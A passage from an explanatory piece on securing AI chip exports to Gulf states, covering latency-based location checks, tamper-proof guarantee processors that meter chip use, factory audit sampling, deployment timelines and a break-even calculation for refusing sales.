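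Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that takes t milliseconds comes from a chip at most 100 × t kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 6,500 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 65 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a compliant chip may appear to be out of range.

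A smuggler could try to extract a chip's key and leave another device in Abu Dhabi that uses it to answer location checks. Chips that are switched off or kept off the network don't answer, so someone still has to inspect the site in person. A correct reply also doesn't show who is using the chip.

Location verification is the hardware check closest to use, because it needs little beyond a protected key and a network of servers. The diffusion rule would have accepted signal timing as evidence that chips had stayed in the country, and the Chip Security Act would make some form of location tracking compulsory. In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software that could help show where its chips are, but data-centre owners choose whether to install it. The software helps owners find missing equipment, but it is much less useful against an owner who wants to hide where the chips are.

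### Chips that limit their own use

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would go further by sealing the AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. This processor would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out of the chip. It could then produce signed statements about what the chip has done, or block jobs that break agreed rules.

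One possible rule is an allowance of operations that runs down as the chip works. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 10^21 operations

in a 30-day month. If the exporter topped up each chip by that amount every month, the owner would notice nothing. If the exporter stopped, the chips would stop within weeks. The exporter would keep after delivery the leverage that it now loses.

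A government that wants chips nobody can cut off, as several have since June 2026, has good reason to dislike this arrangement, because the chips would come with a cut-off switch. Aarne and Petrie accept that a bloc that designed the guarantee processor could hide flaws in it and use them to restrict another bloc's chips. They suggest open designs that all sides can inspect, or two processors from rival blocs that must agree before anything leaves the chip. As an example, they say that using two processors might add 10 per cent to a chip's cost instead of 5 per cent.

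Somebody also has to check that factories build the mechanism correctly. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The chance of sampling a single doctored chip would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore helps against a secret training cluster, which needs thousands of chips, but hardly helps against the theft of a model's weights, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

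The added circuitry would take up little of the chip. Ansari describes a related design that spreads 10,000 security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would equal about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nvidia's chips already contain counters that record operations, but engineers built them for finding faults, and an owner could access them through the chip's basic software.

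Time is the larger obstacle. Ansari found no working prototype of chips that meter their own use, and cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. The GB300s now going to the Gulf will be obsolete by then, so they can't be used to secure the present deals. The realistic tools for those deals are location checks, inspections and the threat of refusing the next batch.

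### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation helps to show what people who disagree about the Gulf deals are disagreeing about. Let d be the chance that a buyer diverts or misuses the chips, and H the harm if that happens. Let s be the share of the same capability that the buyer could get elsewhere, from Huawei for example, and V the value of the sale and of the relationship that goes with it. Denial pays if

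d × H × (1 − s) > V

The factor (1 − s) is there because refusing a sale prevents only the harm that the buyer couldn't have done anyway.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose H = 100, s = 0.25 and V = 10.

| d | s | Harm prevented | Does denial pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 100 × 0.75 = 15 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 × 100 × 0.75 = 3.75 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 100 × 0.4 = 8 | No |

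With s at 0.25, the answer changes when d passes 10/75, or about 0.13. With d at 0.2, it changes when s reaches 0.5. A small difference of opinion about the buyer, or a few successful years for Huawei, is enough to reverse the policy.

Nobody can measure d or H. Years of investigation have not established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, even though that case concerns past sales. H is even harder to estimate, because it ranges from a few more hacks of company networks to a decisive advantage in war. Somebody who sets H at 1,000 will refuse the sale even at d = 0.05. Analysts can estimate s from Huawei's output, though it depends on what the buyer wants the chips for. It is low for a Gulf state that wants to train frontier models and much higher for one that wants to run a chatbot for its civil service. The revenue in V is easy to calculate, since 35,000 chips at $40,000 each come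 to $1.4 billion. But V also includes the goodwill of a government that helps against Iran, and nobody can put a price on that goodwill.

The inequality compares only refusal with a free sale. Conditions add a third choice, because they lower d at some cost to V. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspections and customer checks cut d from 0.2 to 0.08 and make the deal worth 8 instead of 10. With s back at 0.25, the expected harm is

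0.08 × 100 × 0.75 = 6

The conditional sale then leaves a gain of 2, while the free sale would have lost 5 and refusal gains nothing. But if the conditions brought d down only to 0.12, the expected harm would be 9 and refusal would be better. Outsiders can't judge whether the conditions on the Gulf licences lowered d enough to justify the sales as long as the Commerce Department doesn't disclose the terms for G42 and Humain.
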